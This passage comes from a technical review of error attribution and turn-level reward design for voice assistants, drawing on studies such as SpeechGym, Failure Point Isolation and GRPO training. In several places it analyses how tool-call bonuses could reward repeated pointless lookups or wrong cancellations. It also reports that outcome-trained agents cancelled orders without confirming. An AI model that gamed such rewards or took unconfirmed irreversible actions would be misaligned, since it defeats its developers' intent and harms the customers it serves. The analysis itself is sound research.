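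The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the cause. They measured it with F1, which combines precision (the share of its accusations that are correct) and recall (the share of a component's failures that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A basic version used the length and timing of the requests and how the second request differed from the first. Its average F1 was 0.51. The full version added the recogniser's confidence, the length of the recording, whether the assistant had assigned the same intent to both requests, and phrases such as "What do you mean?" These additions raised the average F1 to 0.67 and the F1 for recogniser errors from 0.59 to 0.72. The full version identified 230 of 317 misheard requests, but wrongly attributed errors to the recogniser in 55 of the 387 requests in which nothing had gone wrong.

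These scores exclude some of the hardest cases because Sano and colleagues left out pairs with identical text. A caller who said "fifteen" twice and had it transcribed as "fifty" both times would not be in the data. Yet *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), which followed people at home for a month, found that plain repetition was their most frequent way of dealing with an error.

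Many callers don't try again after an error. The same home study found no retry after 108 of 346 errors, so a developer who counted silence as success would have misrecorded almost a third of them. Whether people try again also seems to depend on the cause of the error. Sano and colleagues compare their sample of rephrased requests with an earlier analysis of all requests to another assistant. Unsupported actions caused 1.4% of errors in the rephrased requests and 14% in the earlier analysis, probably because people give up when an assistant tells them that it can't do something. Mishearing caused 57% of errors in the rephrased requests and 12% in the earlier analysis. The assistants were different, but repetitions probably make the recogniser look responsible for a larger share of failures than it is.

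A repetition can help correct an error as well as identify the component at fault, because it may contain the right words. *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes a model that uses the second request, including how its words sound, to rewrite the misheard first one. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that trained recognisers on users' corrections, mainly to help with rare terms. Both uses depend on the recogniser transcribing the correction accurately.

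### Finding the failed component in the logs

Failure Point Isolation, the Amazon system behind the first-failing-stage test, combines callers' reactions with records from inside the assistant. Khaziev and colleagues trained it on part of a collection of about 11.5 million Alexa requests in eight languages. People had marked each request as correct or assigned it one of five errors:

- the device woke up when nobody had addressed it;
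- the recogniser transcribed the request wrongly;
- the language-understanding component chose the wrong topic or intent;
- the assistant failed to identify a name in the request, such as a song or a device;
- every earlier stage worked, but the assistant took the wrong action.

In one of the paper's examples, a user says "Open the garage door" and the recogniser writes "Open the garbage door". The assistant replies that it can't find a door called "garbage", and the user repeats the request. This time the recogniser drops "the", but the door still opens. The first request counts as a recogniser error and the second as correct.

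The model runs after the conversation, so it can use the next turn as well as the previous one. It also receives the assistant's replies, the time between turns, each component's confidence scores and predictions, and a record of which subsystem produced each reply. The researchers tested different combinations of these inputs on about 58,000 sessions with more careful labels. The F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

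| Model | F1 for recogniser errors | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request only | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| With the assistant's reply | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| With the previous and next turns as well | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| With component logs as well | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| Best version, with extra training of the language model | 55.1 | 53.5 |
| One human annotator | 61.5 | 57.4 |

Including the neighbouring turns raised the score for recogniser errors by about nine points. Adding only the recogniser's logs to the conversation raised it by another nine, from 40.3 to 49.4. A developer who has callers' reactions but no confidence scores therefore lacks evidence that is about as useful as the reactions.

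The averages make the task look easier than it is because they include correct requests, which the best version of the model identified with an F1 of 94.1. Over the five kinds of error alone, the average is about 45 for the model and 51 for the annotator. The annotator's overall average of 57.4 may also be too high. An expert made the final decision only when the annotator disagreed with a group of machine-learning models, so a mistake the annotator shared with the models would have counted as correct.

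If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 55 would mean that 45% of the requests the model attributed to the recogniser had failed for another reason or not failed at all, and that the model missed 45% of the recogniser's real errors. The model can still be useful for deciding which component needs work, since some of these mistakes cancel out in a monthly total, but they don't cancel out when each attribution is used as a training label.

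Khaziev and colleagues did not train the assistant on the results. They note that the labels allow only one failed component per request and don't identify which part of that component failed. Both limits would matter to anyone who did train an assistant this way. The model's inputs also do not include the audio, so if the speech recognizer transcribes a request wrongly but with high confidence, and the caller never challenges the error, the model would probably count the request as correct.

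### Training on every failure or only on the component's own

*Self-Healing Through Error Detection, Attribution, and Retraining*, by MacLaughlin, Rumshisky and colleagues on another Amazon team, comes closest to testing attribution directly. It studies domain classifiers, which decide which part of Alexa should handle a request. Each domain has its own classifier, which outputs yes or no. For example, the Books classifier should output yes for "Read the great gatsby".

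The team first used a model of user satisfaction, trained on conversations that people had labelled, to flag conversations that had gone badly from the user's point of view. The negative feedback in the experiment was therefore predicted dissatisfaction, not actual complaints. Hand-written filters then removed requests that a fixed rule had handled instead of the domain classifier. Finally, a version of Failure Point Isolation estimated whether the classifier was at fault in each remaining failure.

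To train this last model, the team reused requests whose domains humans had already checked. They labeled a request as a classifier error if the live system had chosen a different domain from the human-checked one, so they needed no new annotation.

A failed request shows that the chosen domain may be wrong, but not which domain is right. The team therefore added each failure to the training data as a negative example. If the assistant had sent a request to Books and the user was unhappy, the label became "not Books". These labels can make the domain classifier worse when the recogniser caused the failure. In a hypothetical case, a caller asks for another title and the recogniser transcribes the request as "read the great gatsby". Books is the right domain for that text, but the label would train the classifier not to choose it.

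The researchers compared three versions of the added data with the existing classifier. Within each domain, all three versions contained the same number of added requests. The figures are relative changes in F1 on rare requests.

| Domain | All flagged failures | Only those the classifier handled | Only those attributed to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | −1.8% | −2.2% | +1.7% |
| Calendar | −7.0% | −4.4% | +1.5% |
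| Cinema show times | +14.7% | +12.2% | +10.8% |
| Communication | −11.1% | −11.8% | −1.3% |
| Daily briefing | +0.1% | −1.6% | +1.3% |
| General media | −21.9% | −23.5% | −6.3% |
| Global | −1.5% | −4.0% | −0.4% |
| Shopping | −0.8% | −0.8% | +0.3% |
| Video | −1.0% | −0.6% | +0.4% |

Adding all flagged failures made the classifier worse in seven of the nine domains. Adding only the attributed ones improved it in six, and the improvement was statistically significant in five. Using only the attributed failures gave a better result than using all of them in every domain except cinema show times. The middle column shows that the benefit came from estimating whether the classifier had made the mistake, not just from knowing that it had handled the request.

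The gains were mostly small. The five significant improvements average 3.1%, but only 1.2% without cinema show times, a domain where adding all the failures worked even better.

MacLaughlin and colleagues accepted only attributions with a confidence above 0.9. This raised the attribution model's precision from 0.69 at the ordinary threshold to about 0.85 in many domains, but lowered its recall from 0.59 to about 0.16. Suppose the flagged requests include 1,000 real classifier errors. At the ordinary threshold, the model would find 590 of them and wrongly blame the classifier for about 265 other requests. At the strict threshold, it would find only 160 and wrongly blame the classifier for about 28. A service with as much traffic as Alexa can miss most of the errors because more arrive every day, but a small company might not collect enough. The strict threshold may also select mainly errors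 that are easy to recognise, which would leave the classifier's harder mistakes uncorrected.

The attribution model performed worst in the three domains where training on its attributions did harm, with an F1 of 0.31 to 0.42 compared with 0.64 overall. But when the researchers read the added requests from these domains, most did contain classifier errors. Some were ambiguous without the rest of the conversation, which the attribution model had and the classifier did not. An error can therefore be attributed to the right component and still make a bad training example if that component lacked the information it needed. Penalizing a language model for words it never received poses the same problem.

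The researchers trained a classifier on a fixed set of examples and tested it separately. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, and don't report how many of the unattributed failures came from mishearing. The result supports the general claim that blaming one component for every unhappy user can make that component worse, but it applies to a dialogue policy only by analogy.

### Assistants that learn from reactions in 2025 and 2026

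Baidu's voice assistant, DuerOS, learns from users' reactions when to ask for clarification. *Reward-Driven Interaction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether the user will be satisfied with a planned reply. If the predicted satisfaction is too low, the assistant asks for clarification instead of giving that reply. The model learned from 32 million examples labelled according to what users did next. Its input includes several of the recogniser's alternative transcripts, because large differences between them may indicate a recognition error.

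An earlier version of the model had missed about 230 of 330 dissatisfied sessions in a sample, and recogniser errors accounted for 48% of the misses. The researchers added two training tasks, one to help with the kind of rare wording that recogniser errors produce and one to help with less common topics. In a live test, the new model caught 38 of 119 recogniser errors and 10 of 61 language-understanding errors, up from 30 and 5 with the old model. It still missed about two-thirds of the recogniser errors, though it had to predict them before the user could react.

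Shen and colleagues also report that satisfaction rose from 68.4% to 70.1%, as judged by experts who read 1,000 requests from each group. The standard error of that difference is about two points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) attribute users' reactions to a single component, the one that decides whether the assistant should respond. They want to stop the assistant from responding to a television or to people talking to each other. If the user says "stop" or ignores the reply, the system treats its response as a mistake. If it stays quiet and the user repeats the request, it treats its silence as a mistake. It stores a description of the conditions, such as the noise level and rate of speech, and uses it in later decisions. On requests with noise or other difficulties, this method cut the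 error rate from 34.2% to 25.9% at one setting. On clean audio at a lower threshold, the error rate rose from 41.9% to 53.0%.

The study doesn't establish that the reactions were good evidence. The system learned from errors that people had labelled, and Saraswat and colleagues did not measure how often their rules interpreted a reaction correctly. They acknowledge that silence might mean disengagement, satisfaction or a natural pause. The rules also have no category for a mishearing. If a caller says "Stop!" after hearing "I've cancelled order fifty", the rules would count the earlier request as speech meant for somebody else, even though the caller was talking to the assistant.

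Work on text assistants sorts users' reactions more finely, but by what the user did rather than what caused the reaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) separates rephrasing, complaints with and without a correction, requests for clarification and praise, and found such feedback to be a noisy learning signal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses similar categories and gives "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" as an example of a complaint with a correction. In a typed chat, that complaint means the model failed to use what the user typed, but on the telephone it could follow a mishearing, a reasoning error or a mistake in the synthesised reply.

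This ambiguity matters if developers train directly on the follow-up. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares how likely the model was to write each word of its reply with how likely it would have been if it had known the user's next message:

learning signal = log π(word | conversation, next message) − log π(word | conversation)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the reply. If a user who asked for only "yes" or "no" objects to a longer answer, the extra words become less likely. If the transcript in a cascade reads "cancel order fifty", the assistant confirms that it has cancelled order fifty, and the caller says "No, fifteen", the signal for the word "fifty" would be negative. Training would then make the model less likely to repeat the number in its transcript, even though it should repeat that number whenever the transcript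 is right. The method was designed for typed messages, and this consequence for speech is inferred from the formula.

Recent text systems add a separate step to find the cause of a problem before they change anything. One, also named *TRACE*, traces faults through a system's steps after first detecting that a user is dissatisfied. A simple yes-or-no prompt detected dissatisfaction as well as a detailed list of eight kinds of signal. Finding the step responsible was harder, with an accuracy of 72.7% on 60 cases. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for users of high-performance computers. The system applies 28 rules in order and assigns each problem according to the first that fits. A language model audits the decision, and a human expert reviews disputed cases.

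*AskALCF* also evaluates the system's retrieved documents without looking at its answer, so a bad answer can't influence how the search is judged. The developer of a voice assistant could similarly have someone compare the recording with the transcript before learning how the call ended.

Automatic analysis of the audio could help, but it also makes mistakes. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) tests a detector that finds recognition errors and names the acoustic problem behind them. Of the errors it found that were caused by background noise, it attributed 24.5% to clean audio. A developer who relied on it would sometimes look for a fault in the recogniser when the problem was background noise.

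### Failures that more than one component could have prevented

*SkillEvo* (2026) sorts failed customer-support conversations by who can fix them. If the assistant lacked a fact that a human agent had supplied, the system updates the assistant's knowledge. If an update couldn't fix the failure, or the evaluation was unreliable, it leaves the knowledge alone. This rule is sensible when each failure has one possible remedy, but often either a better recogniser or a question to the caller could fix a mishearing.

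Accurate attribution can then make a policy worse. Suppose the developer of the invented shop's assistant traces every failed call to its first cause and removes the recogniser's failures from the policy's training data. Acting at once succeeds in 80 of every 100 calls, and mishearing causes all 20 failures. Reading the number back succeeds in 97. Removing the failures raises both recorded success rates to 100%. After the deduction for the extra turn, acting at once scores 1.00 and reading back scores 0.95. The transcript grader gave the same scores, so training would again remove the read-back.

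A less accurate method would do less damage. If it found only 55% of the misheard failures, acting at once would score 80/89, or 0.90, and reading back would score about 0.94. The ranking reverses when the method finds about three-quarters of those failures. Like the shop's other results, these come from invented figures.

The developer can avoid the problem by giving the recogniser the call's recording and corrected text as a training example, while keeping the failure in the policy's data with its original reward. This choice did not arise for Amazon's domain classifiers, because a classifier can't ask the caller to repeat an order number.

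## How to credit single turns when the first mistake was a mishearing

A developer who keeps a failed call in the policy's training data must still decide which turns should lose reward. This is difficult after a mishearing because the damage usually appears later than the mistake.

Suppose the assistant hears "fifty" and the shop has no order fifty. It looks up the order and gets an error. Instead of asking the caller to repeat the number, it retries the same lookup until it reaches the step limit. The call scores zero, the same as a call in which the assistant did nothing.

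### How one wrong value uses up a call

Fan and colleagues saw this sequence in SpeechGym, where a call that reaches 50 steps gets an outcome reward of zero. They ran the same tasks in speech and in text and compared how often each problem occurred.

| Problem | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for a name, number or code | 32% | 2% |
| Tool errors | 42% | 26% |
| Agent repeats the same failing call | 29% | 18% |

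The jump from 2% to 32% is strong evidence that the agent misheard the values, because the tasks, tools and scoring were the same in text and speech. The other two rows show smaller increases. Agents in text also got stuck repeating a failing call in 18% of runs, so most of the 29% in speech probably reflects a habit unrelated to hearing. An agent that changed its approach after the first error would limit the damage, whatever caused the error, so it makes sense to blame the policy for the repeated calls even when it could not have avoided the mishearing.

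### Four attempts at the same call

Fan and colleagues trained their agent with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (return − group average) / group standard deviation

The return is the total reward of an attempt. Training makes the assistant's words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a simulated caller asks a cascade four times to cancel order fifteen, with different line noise each time. In all four attempts, the assistant greets the caller and then cancels whichever order is in the transcript. The recogniser writes "fifteen" three times and "fifty" once, so the returns are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73.

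These advantages cancel for the greeting because the assistant said the same words in the same situation every time. All four updates apply to the same probability and their weights add up to zero, so the failed attempt doesn't make the assistant any less likely to say hello.

The cancellation of the order is more complicated because the transcripts differ. As a simplification, we can split the update into two parts. One part affects the habit of acting without asking. All four attempts share this habit, so this part cancels out, as the update for the greeting does. The other part makes the assistant more likely to obey a transcript that contains "fifteen" and less likely to obey one that contains "fifty".

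When another caller wants order fifty and the recogniser writes "fifteen" in one attempt, the second part has the opposite effect. Over many calls, the two effects cancel if both errors are equally common. If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" more often than the reverse, the assistant correctly learns to trust "fifty" less.

The assistant learns nothing about reading the number back, because it never tried it. Now suppose the transcript has "fifty" in all four attempts and the assistant reads the number back in one of them. That attempt succeeds and earns 0.95 after the deduction for the extra turn, while the others earn 0. The advantages are +1.73 for the read-back and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO can therefore credit the right decision without anyone identifying the mishearing, as long as at least one attempt handles it differently.

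Whether the greeting's updates really cancel depends on the version of GRPO. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), a study of rewards for this kind of training, gives the standard formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If the three successes take 10 steps each and the failure repeats a bad call until step 50, the greeting gets a total weight of

3 × 0.577/10 − 1.732/50 = +0.14

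The assistant would then become slightly more likely to use that greeting for no good reason. Each repeated call would also get only a fifth of the penalty it would have got in a 10-step failure. *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (Dong, Huang and Wang, 2026), a study of speech translation, used a version that avoids both problems by dividing by the total length of the group.

### Rewarding each tool call

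A group in which every attempt scores zero has no effect on GRPO training. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common obstacle when training text models to use tools over several turns. The problem was severe in SpeechGym. With the outcome reward alone, only 16% of groups had any variation in their returns, so the other 84% contributed nothing to training.

This is why Fan and colleagues added their turn-level reward of plus or minus 0.1 for each tool call. They credited each step with its own reward and all later ones, discounted by 1% per step:

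G(t) = r(t) + 0.99 r(t+1) + 0.99² r(t+2) + …

With this reward, returns varied within 99.6% of groups. Four failed attempts might now have returns of 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so training can favour those in which more calls worked.

The researchers trained Qwen3-Omni, a speech-to-speech model. A frozen copy of the same model played the caller. Training adjusted a small set of added weights in the part that interprets audio and chooses actions, and left the part that produces speech unchanged. The researchers then tested the model without further training on τ-Voice, a benchmark with a different simulated caller, different synthetic voices and telephone-quality sound.

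| Result on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed | 24% | 62% |
| Retail tasks completed | 45% | 73% |
| Telecoms tasks completed | 4% | 24% |
| All tasks completed | 24% | 53% |
| Recovers after a mishearing | 42% | 62% |
| Makes a change it should not have made | 23% | 10% |
| Gets stuck repeating a failing call | 14% | 5% |

The trained agent also needed slightly fewer turns, 24 on average instead of 26. It asked callers to spell names, retried lookups with the corrected spelling, and tried another way of finding the customer when the first one failed. The agent wasn't rewarded for these strategies directly, but they helped it earn reward indirectly, because a correct spelling turns a failed lookup into a successful one and brings the agent closer to completing the task. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the agent used each strategy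 before and after training, and the untrained model already recovered from some mishearings, so training may have strengthened habits it already had.

This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve recovery from mishearing. Its main weakness is that τ-Voice uses the same set of tasks as SpeechGym. The researchers point out that every conversation is new, so the agent can't replay memorised answers. But an agent that has already dealt with a customer's name or order number many times may recognise it more easily in a different voice. A test with new customers would give a better estimate of how the agent would handle real callers.

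### What the tool bonus rewards

Fan and colleagues argue that the environment labels mishearings automatically, because a call with a misheard value fails and a call with the correct value succeeds. That is true only when the misheard value doesn't exist in the database. If the assistant mishears an order number as fifty and order fifty exists, cancelling it still earns +0.1.

The outcome reward usually outweighs that mistake. If one attempt cancels order fifty and another reads the number back and cancels order fifteen, their returns are about 0.1 and 1.1, so training favours the read-back. But suppose all four attempts in a group fail. Three cancel order fifty, and in the fourth the assistant asks for the number again and the caller hangs up. The returns are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The advantages are +0.58 for each wrong cancellation and −1.73 for the attempt that asked, the same as if the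 three cancellations had been successes, so training would discourage asking again.

Making the bonus smaller would not help. With a bonus of 0.01 instead of 0.1, both the differences between the returns and their standard deviation would be a tenth as large, so the advantages would stay the same. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this for groups in which every attempt fails and the bonus accounts for nearly all the variation. In SpeechGym, most groups fit that description at first, so the tool bonus alone determined what the agent learned from them.

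In Fan and colleagues' test, unauthorised or wrong changes fell from 23% to 10% of tasks, so this problem didn't dominate their training. One reason may be that misheard names and long codes rarely match another record, as in the earlier calculation for the invented shop.

The penalty for a failed call also comes later than the mistake. Suppose the assistant accepts "fifty" without checking at step 3, and lookups at steps 4, 5 and 6 fail before the caller hangs up. Only the lookups receive −0.1. Because each step's return includes later rewards, however, the blame spreads backwards:

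| Step | Own reward | Return from that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1: greets the caller | 0 | −0.288 |
| 3: accepts "fifty" | 0 | −0.294 |
| 4: first failed lookup | −0.1 | −0.297 |
| 6: last failed lookup | −0.1 | −0.100 |

The greeting has almost the same return as the decision not to check, and the final pointless lookup has the best return of the four. The returns alone therefore don't identify the mistake, and as before, we have to compare this attempt with others. If the assistant reads the number back at step 3 in another attempt and the next lookup works, step 3 has a higher return in that attempt, while the greeting is the same in both.

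The bonus can even change which policy is best. An assistant that successfully looked up the same order 50 times would collect about 3.95 points after discounting, with no outcome reward. A call that succeeds in 12 steps with six working tool calls earns only about 1.5. Fan and colleagues' agent didn't learn to repeat lookups like this, since its calls got shorter, but the reward doesn't prevent it.

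*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, closes this loophole by giving its bonus only if a call works, changes something, and doesn't repeat an earlier call with the same details. In the invented shop, that rule would stop the endless lookups. But it would still reward cancelling order fifty, and would give no bonus for looking up the account to check which order is open.

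Comparing each call with a correct reference call would remove the reward for cancelling order fifty. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) did this for text agents that handle airline bookings. In its calibrated version, a call that matches the reference earns 1.0, a lookup earns nothing, and a change that doesn't match loses 0.1.

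Their scheme also gives partial credit, which is risky when the agent may have misheard something. A tool call that uses the right tool earns 0.5 plus half the share of details that are correct, so one with three correct details and a misheard date would earn 0.875. Scoring also requires knowing what the caller wanted, so the method works in a simulator but not on ordinary live calls.

### A bonus that can't change the best policy

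The extra reward that Su, Vandyke and colleagues based on predictions of the final reward is an example of potential-based shaping. In general, the developer gives every state of the conversation a score, Φ, for how promising it is. After each turn, the assistant receives

bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the same discount that applies to other rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 0 at the start, 0.2 once the assistant has found the account, and 0.5 once it has an order number. Finding the account earns 0.2 and getting the number earns 0.3. Looking up the account again earns nothing, because the state hasn't changed. When the call ends, Φ returns to 0 and the assistant loses 0.5. The bonuses add up to zero whether the number was right or wrong, so only the outcome reward separates good calls from bad ones.

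The bonuses still cancel in this way with a discount. If the final score is always zero, they add up to −Φ(first state), whatever the assistant does. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) used this theorem in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* to spread experts' scores for whole conversations over the turns of a telephone system that books technician visits. In their version, the differences between states made up nearly the whole reward, and they noted that the total then depended only on how the conversation ended. The method could guide the system only if its description of the final state showed how well the call had gone.

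The theorem also requires that the assistant can't change the scores themselves. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tests bonuses based on how well an agent's predictions come true, and points out that the guarantee doesn't cover them. A score based on a voice assistant's confidence in an order number would have the same flaw, because the assistant could earn more by becoming overconfident.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their tool bonus is not potential-based, but a potential-based one would not have solved their problem. All four attempts at a task start from the same state, so their bonuses would have the same total, and four failures would still receive identical rewards. Counting returns from each turn doesn't help either, because the bonuses then subtract the score of the current state whichever action the assistant takes there, which gives no reason to prefer one action to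 another. Potential-based bonuses can speed up methods that update their estimates after every turn. But to extract a preference from a group of complete failures, a bonus has to favour some failures over others, and the developer has to be right about which ones deserve it.

Zhong and colleagues instead leave the reward alone and make the attempts more varied. They first train a text model on good and bad examples labeled by quality, then mix the labels within each GRPO group. This worked better than the methods they compared it with on a test of tool use over several turns. More variety could help with misheard calls if it led the model to ask for a spelling in at least one attempt, but their experiments used text.

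### Is the outcome reward enough?

Fan and colleagues compared the two rewards by the share of groups in which the reward varied. They don't report a final success rate for a model trained on the outcome reward alone, so their results don't show how much of the rise from 24% to 53% came from the tool bonus. Outcome-only training wastes most of its attempts, but it might have reached a similar success rate with more attempts.

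Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) did make this comparison in an earlier study of a speech model, *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*. They trained an agent on retail tasks with a simulated caller. A language model with access to the correct tool calls scored each turn 1, 0 or −1, and could give −1 to at most one turn per conversation. It gave 0 to errors that followed from the main one and to small errors that the agent later corrected.

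This rule suits an early mishearing better than a penalty for every failed call. If the agent acts on a misheard number and then repeats the mistake ten times, only one turn gets the large penalty, and no turn gets it if the agent corrects the number in time. But the grader would probably give the −1 to the call that used the wrong number, not to the earlier turn in which the agent could have checked it.

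| Training | Tasks completed in speech |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% |
| Outcome reward, speech and text | 34.8% |
| Outcome reward plus turn scores, speech and text | 37.4% |
| Outcome reward plus turn scores, text only | 32.2% |

All three training methods also included mathematics problems to keep the model exploring. Of the 22.6 points gained, 20 came from the outcome reward and 2.6 from the turn scores. The test appears, from the percentages, to have had 115 tasks, so 2.6 points would be three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

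These results may understate how much turn scores help when the agent mishears. The researchers removed the identity check from the speech tests because user IDs often went wrong when the synthesiser read them aloud, so the agent didn't have to recognise the most error-prone values.

Tan and colleagues also got better results from spreading one total score over the whole conversation than from placing each score on its own turn. With GRPO, they summed the turn scores and the outcome into one total. With PPO, which can reward each word separately, they tried putting each score at the end of its turn. This made training unstable, and the text agent's reward during training fell below that of an agent trained on outcomes alone. The researchers suggest that precise placement relies too heavily on the grader blaming the correct turn. Mishearing would make that turn harder to identify, since the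 error often becomes visible only in a later turn.

Tan and colleagues observed that text agents trained on the outcome reward became overconfident and cancelled orders without confirming with the user. These agents received typed requests, so confirmation mattered less than it would on the telephone.

Modecrua and colleagues' results are another reason not to choose turn rewards by intuition. Fan and colleagues cite this study as a precedent for rewarding each turn, but its first set of turn rewards worked badly. That set gave 0.3 for a lookup, 0.1 for any other change that worked, and −0.1 for an error, with larger rewards for calls that matched the reference.

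| Reward for the larger text model | Airline tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 58.0% |
| Outcome only | 68.0% |
| Turn rewards chosen by intuition | 54.0% |
| Turn rewards adjusted to match their link with success | 69.5% |

Successful lookups were almost equally common in conversations that succeeded and in those that failed (50.1% and 50.0%). Because they didn't indicate progress, the researchers cut the reward for lookups to zero. SpeechGym, by contrast, gives the same bonus for a successful lookup as for any other successful call.

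The first set of turn rewards did less harm than the 14-point gap from outcome-only training suggests. The researchers attribute about 70% of the gap to a lower learning rate. A different outcome-only run, with ordinary GRPO and eight times as many training steps, also ended at 54%. The 1.5-point advantage of the adjusted rewards is too small to mean much in a test of 200 conversations.

The case for turn rewards is probably stronger in speech than in text. Modecrua and colleagues' model already completed more than half of its tasks, so many groups contained both successes and failures. In SpeechGym, most groups contained only failures, so even an imperfect extra signal was more valuable.

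### Why a cascade may learn less

SpeechGym trains one model that both hears and acts. When a lookup fails because the agent misheard a number and wrote "fifty", the penalty makes it less likely to write "fifty" for the same audio. Training can therefore improve its hearing as well as its strategy. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the trained model misheard values on τ-Voice, so we can't tell how much better hearing and better strategy each contributed to its results.

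In a cascade, the same penalty reaches only the language model. The model can learn to read numbers back, ask for spellings and stop repeating a failed lookup, but the recogniser will keep writing "fifty" for "fifteen". In the invented shop, the language model does best by reading every number back, which gives an average reward of 0.92 per call. A recogniser that got only 5% of numbers wrong would raise the average to 0.95 without the extra turn.

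Part of SpeechGym's gain may carry over, since asking users to spell words and trying alternative lookups require no access to the audio. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on text still improved from 14.8% to 32.2% when tested in speech, so most of the improvement came from learning the task rather than learning to hear. That figure excludes the identity check, where hearing would have mattered most.

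Some speech models may also work much like cascades internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech models with cascades built on the same language models. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The cascades did better than the speech models in background noise. The study didn't test Qwen3-Omni, and two designs that behave similarly before training may not learn the same things from a reward.

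A cascade does make it easier for a developer to find the turn at fault. In their survey *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that a cascade's intermediate outputs help locate errors, whereas a single model makes responsibility for intermediate decisions harder to identify. They also propose the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a command. In the order-fifteen call, the assistant crosses it when it issues the cancellation. This suggests applying a turn-level penalty to the last turn before the boundary, which is the assistant's last chance to prevent the damage by asking. The survey proposes the boundary for designing and analysing systems, and doesn't test it as a training signal.

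Fan's and Tan's teams trained speech models, and Modecrua's team trained text models on typed conversations. None of them gave turn-level rewards to a language model that works from a recogniser's transcripts, so their results apply to cascades only by analogy. *Robust Spoken Language Understanding with RL-based Value Error Recovery* (2020) is older and closer in design, but covers only single requests. It used a policy gradient to train the component that extracts values from a recogniser's text, and rewarded that component when the values were right after a correction step. It did not change the recogniser.

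A cascade can also repair a transcript during the call without any training. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* describes a system in which a language model detects when the caller is making a correction, finds the part of the earlier transcript it refers to, and edits it. After "No, fifteen", it could change "cancel order fifty" to "cancel order fifteen". The corrected text could serve as a training example for the recogniser before anyone knows how the call ended.

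### Training the recogniser on the result

A developer could also let the reward reach the recogniser. If the recogniser chooses among possible transcripts at random, according to their probabilities, the policy-gradient formula applies to it too:

advantage × ∇ log P(transcript | audio)

Suppose the recogniser transcribes the same recording four times, writing "fifteen" three times and "fifty" once, and the assistant always obeys. The advantages are again +0.58 for each "fifteen" and −1.73 for "fifty". These advantages didn't teach the language model whether to ask, but they can train the recogniser, because all four transcripts come from the same sound. The update makes "fifteen" more likely for that recording and "fifty" less likely.

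In *Do as I mean, not as I say*, Rao, Dheram and colleagues (2021) trained Amazon's recognisers in roughly this way, but they scored the meaning of single requests rather than the success of whole calls. They counted a wrong intent or a wrong value, such as the time for an alarm, as an error of meaning. In one test with 500,000 requests, they trained only the recogniser, not the language-understanding component.

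| Recogniser trained to reduce | Fewer word errors | Fewer errors of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Word errors only | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Word errors and errors of meaning | 7.0% | 4.0% |

These figures are reductions relative to the original recogniser. Rewarding correct meaning made the recogniser somewhat less accurate on words overall but more accurate on the words that mattered. Rao and colleagues also trained the recogniser and the understanding component together on recordings that had correct meanings but no human transcripts. Errors of meaning fell by another 5.9% in both test sets, and word errors fell by 1% to 2%. This makes the method attractive for live services, where a developer may learn what a customer wanted to order without anyone transcribing the call. However, the researchers used annotated meanings, and real outcomes would be noisier.

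In a more recent translation study, Dong and colleagues tested three ways of dividing credit between a transcript and a translation. Their model, trained with GRPO, listens to English speech, writes a transcript, and then writes a translation. It can still use the audio when it translates, but it relies heavily on the transcript. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. The two figures in each cell come from two sets of recordings.

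| Transcript credited for | Translation credited for | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | Both results | 5.45%, 5.42% | 34.2, 28.8 |
| Both results | Translation only | 5.47%, 5.49% | 33.7, 28.6 |
| Transcription only | Translation only | 5.35%, 5.42% | 32.3, 26.9 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the transcript gets credit for the resulting translation. Giving that credit raised BLEU by 1.4 and 1.7 points and hardly changed the word error rate. The difference was smaller on a second measure of translation quality, and the researchers had chosen the training settings for the version in the top row. Still, the result suggests that judging each component only by its own output can lose useful information.

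A drawback of rewarding only the final result is that transcripts can become less accurate. When Dong and colleagues removed the transcription reward, the word error rate was 6.8% on both sets of recordings, compared with about 5.4% with it. On one set, that was worse than before training. The translations were about as good either way, so the model could apparently write a less accurate transcript without lowering its final score.

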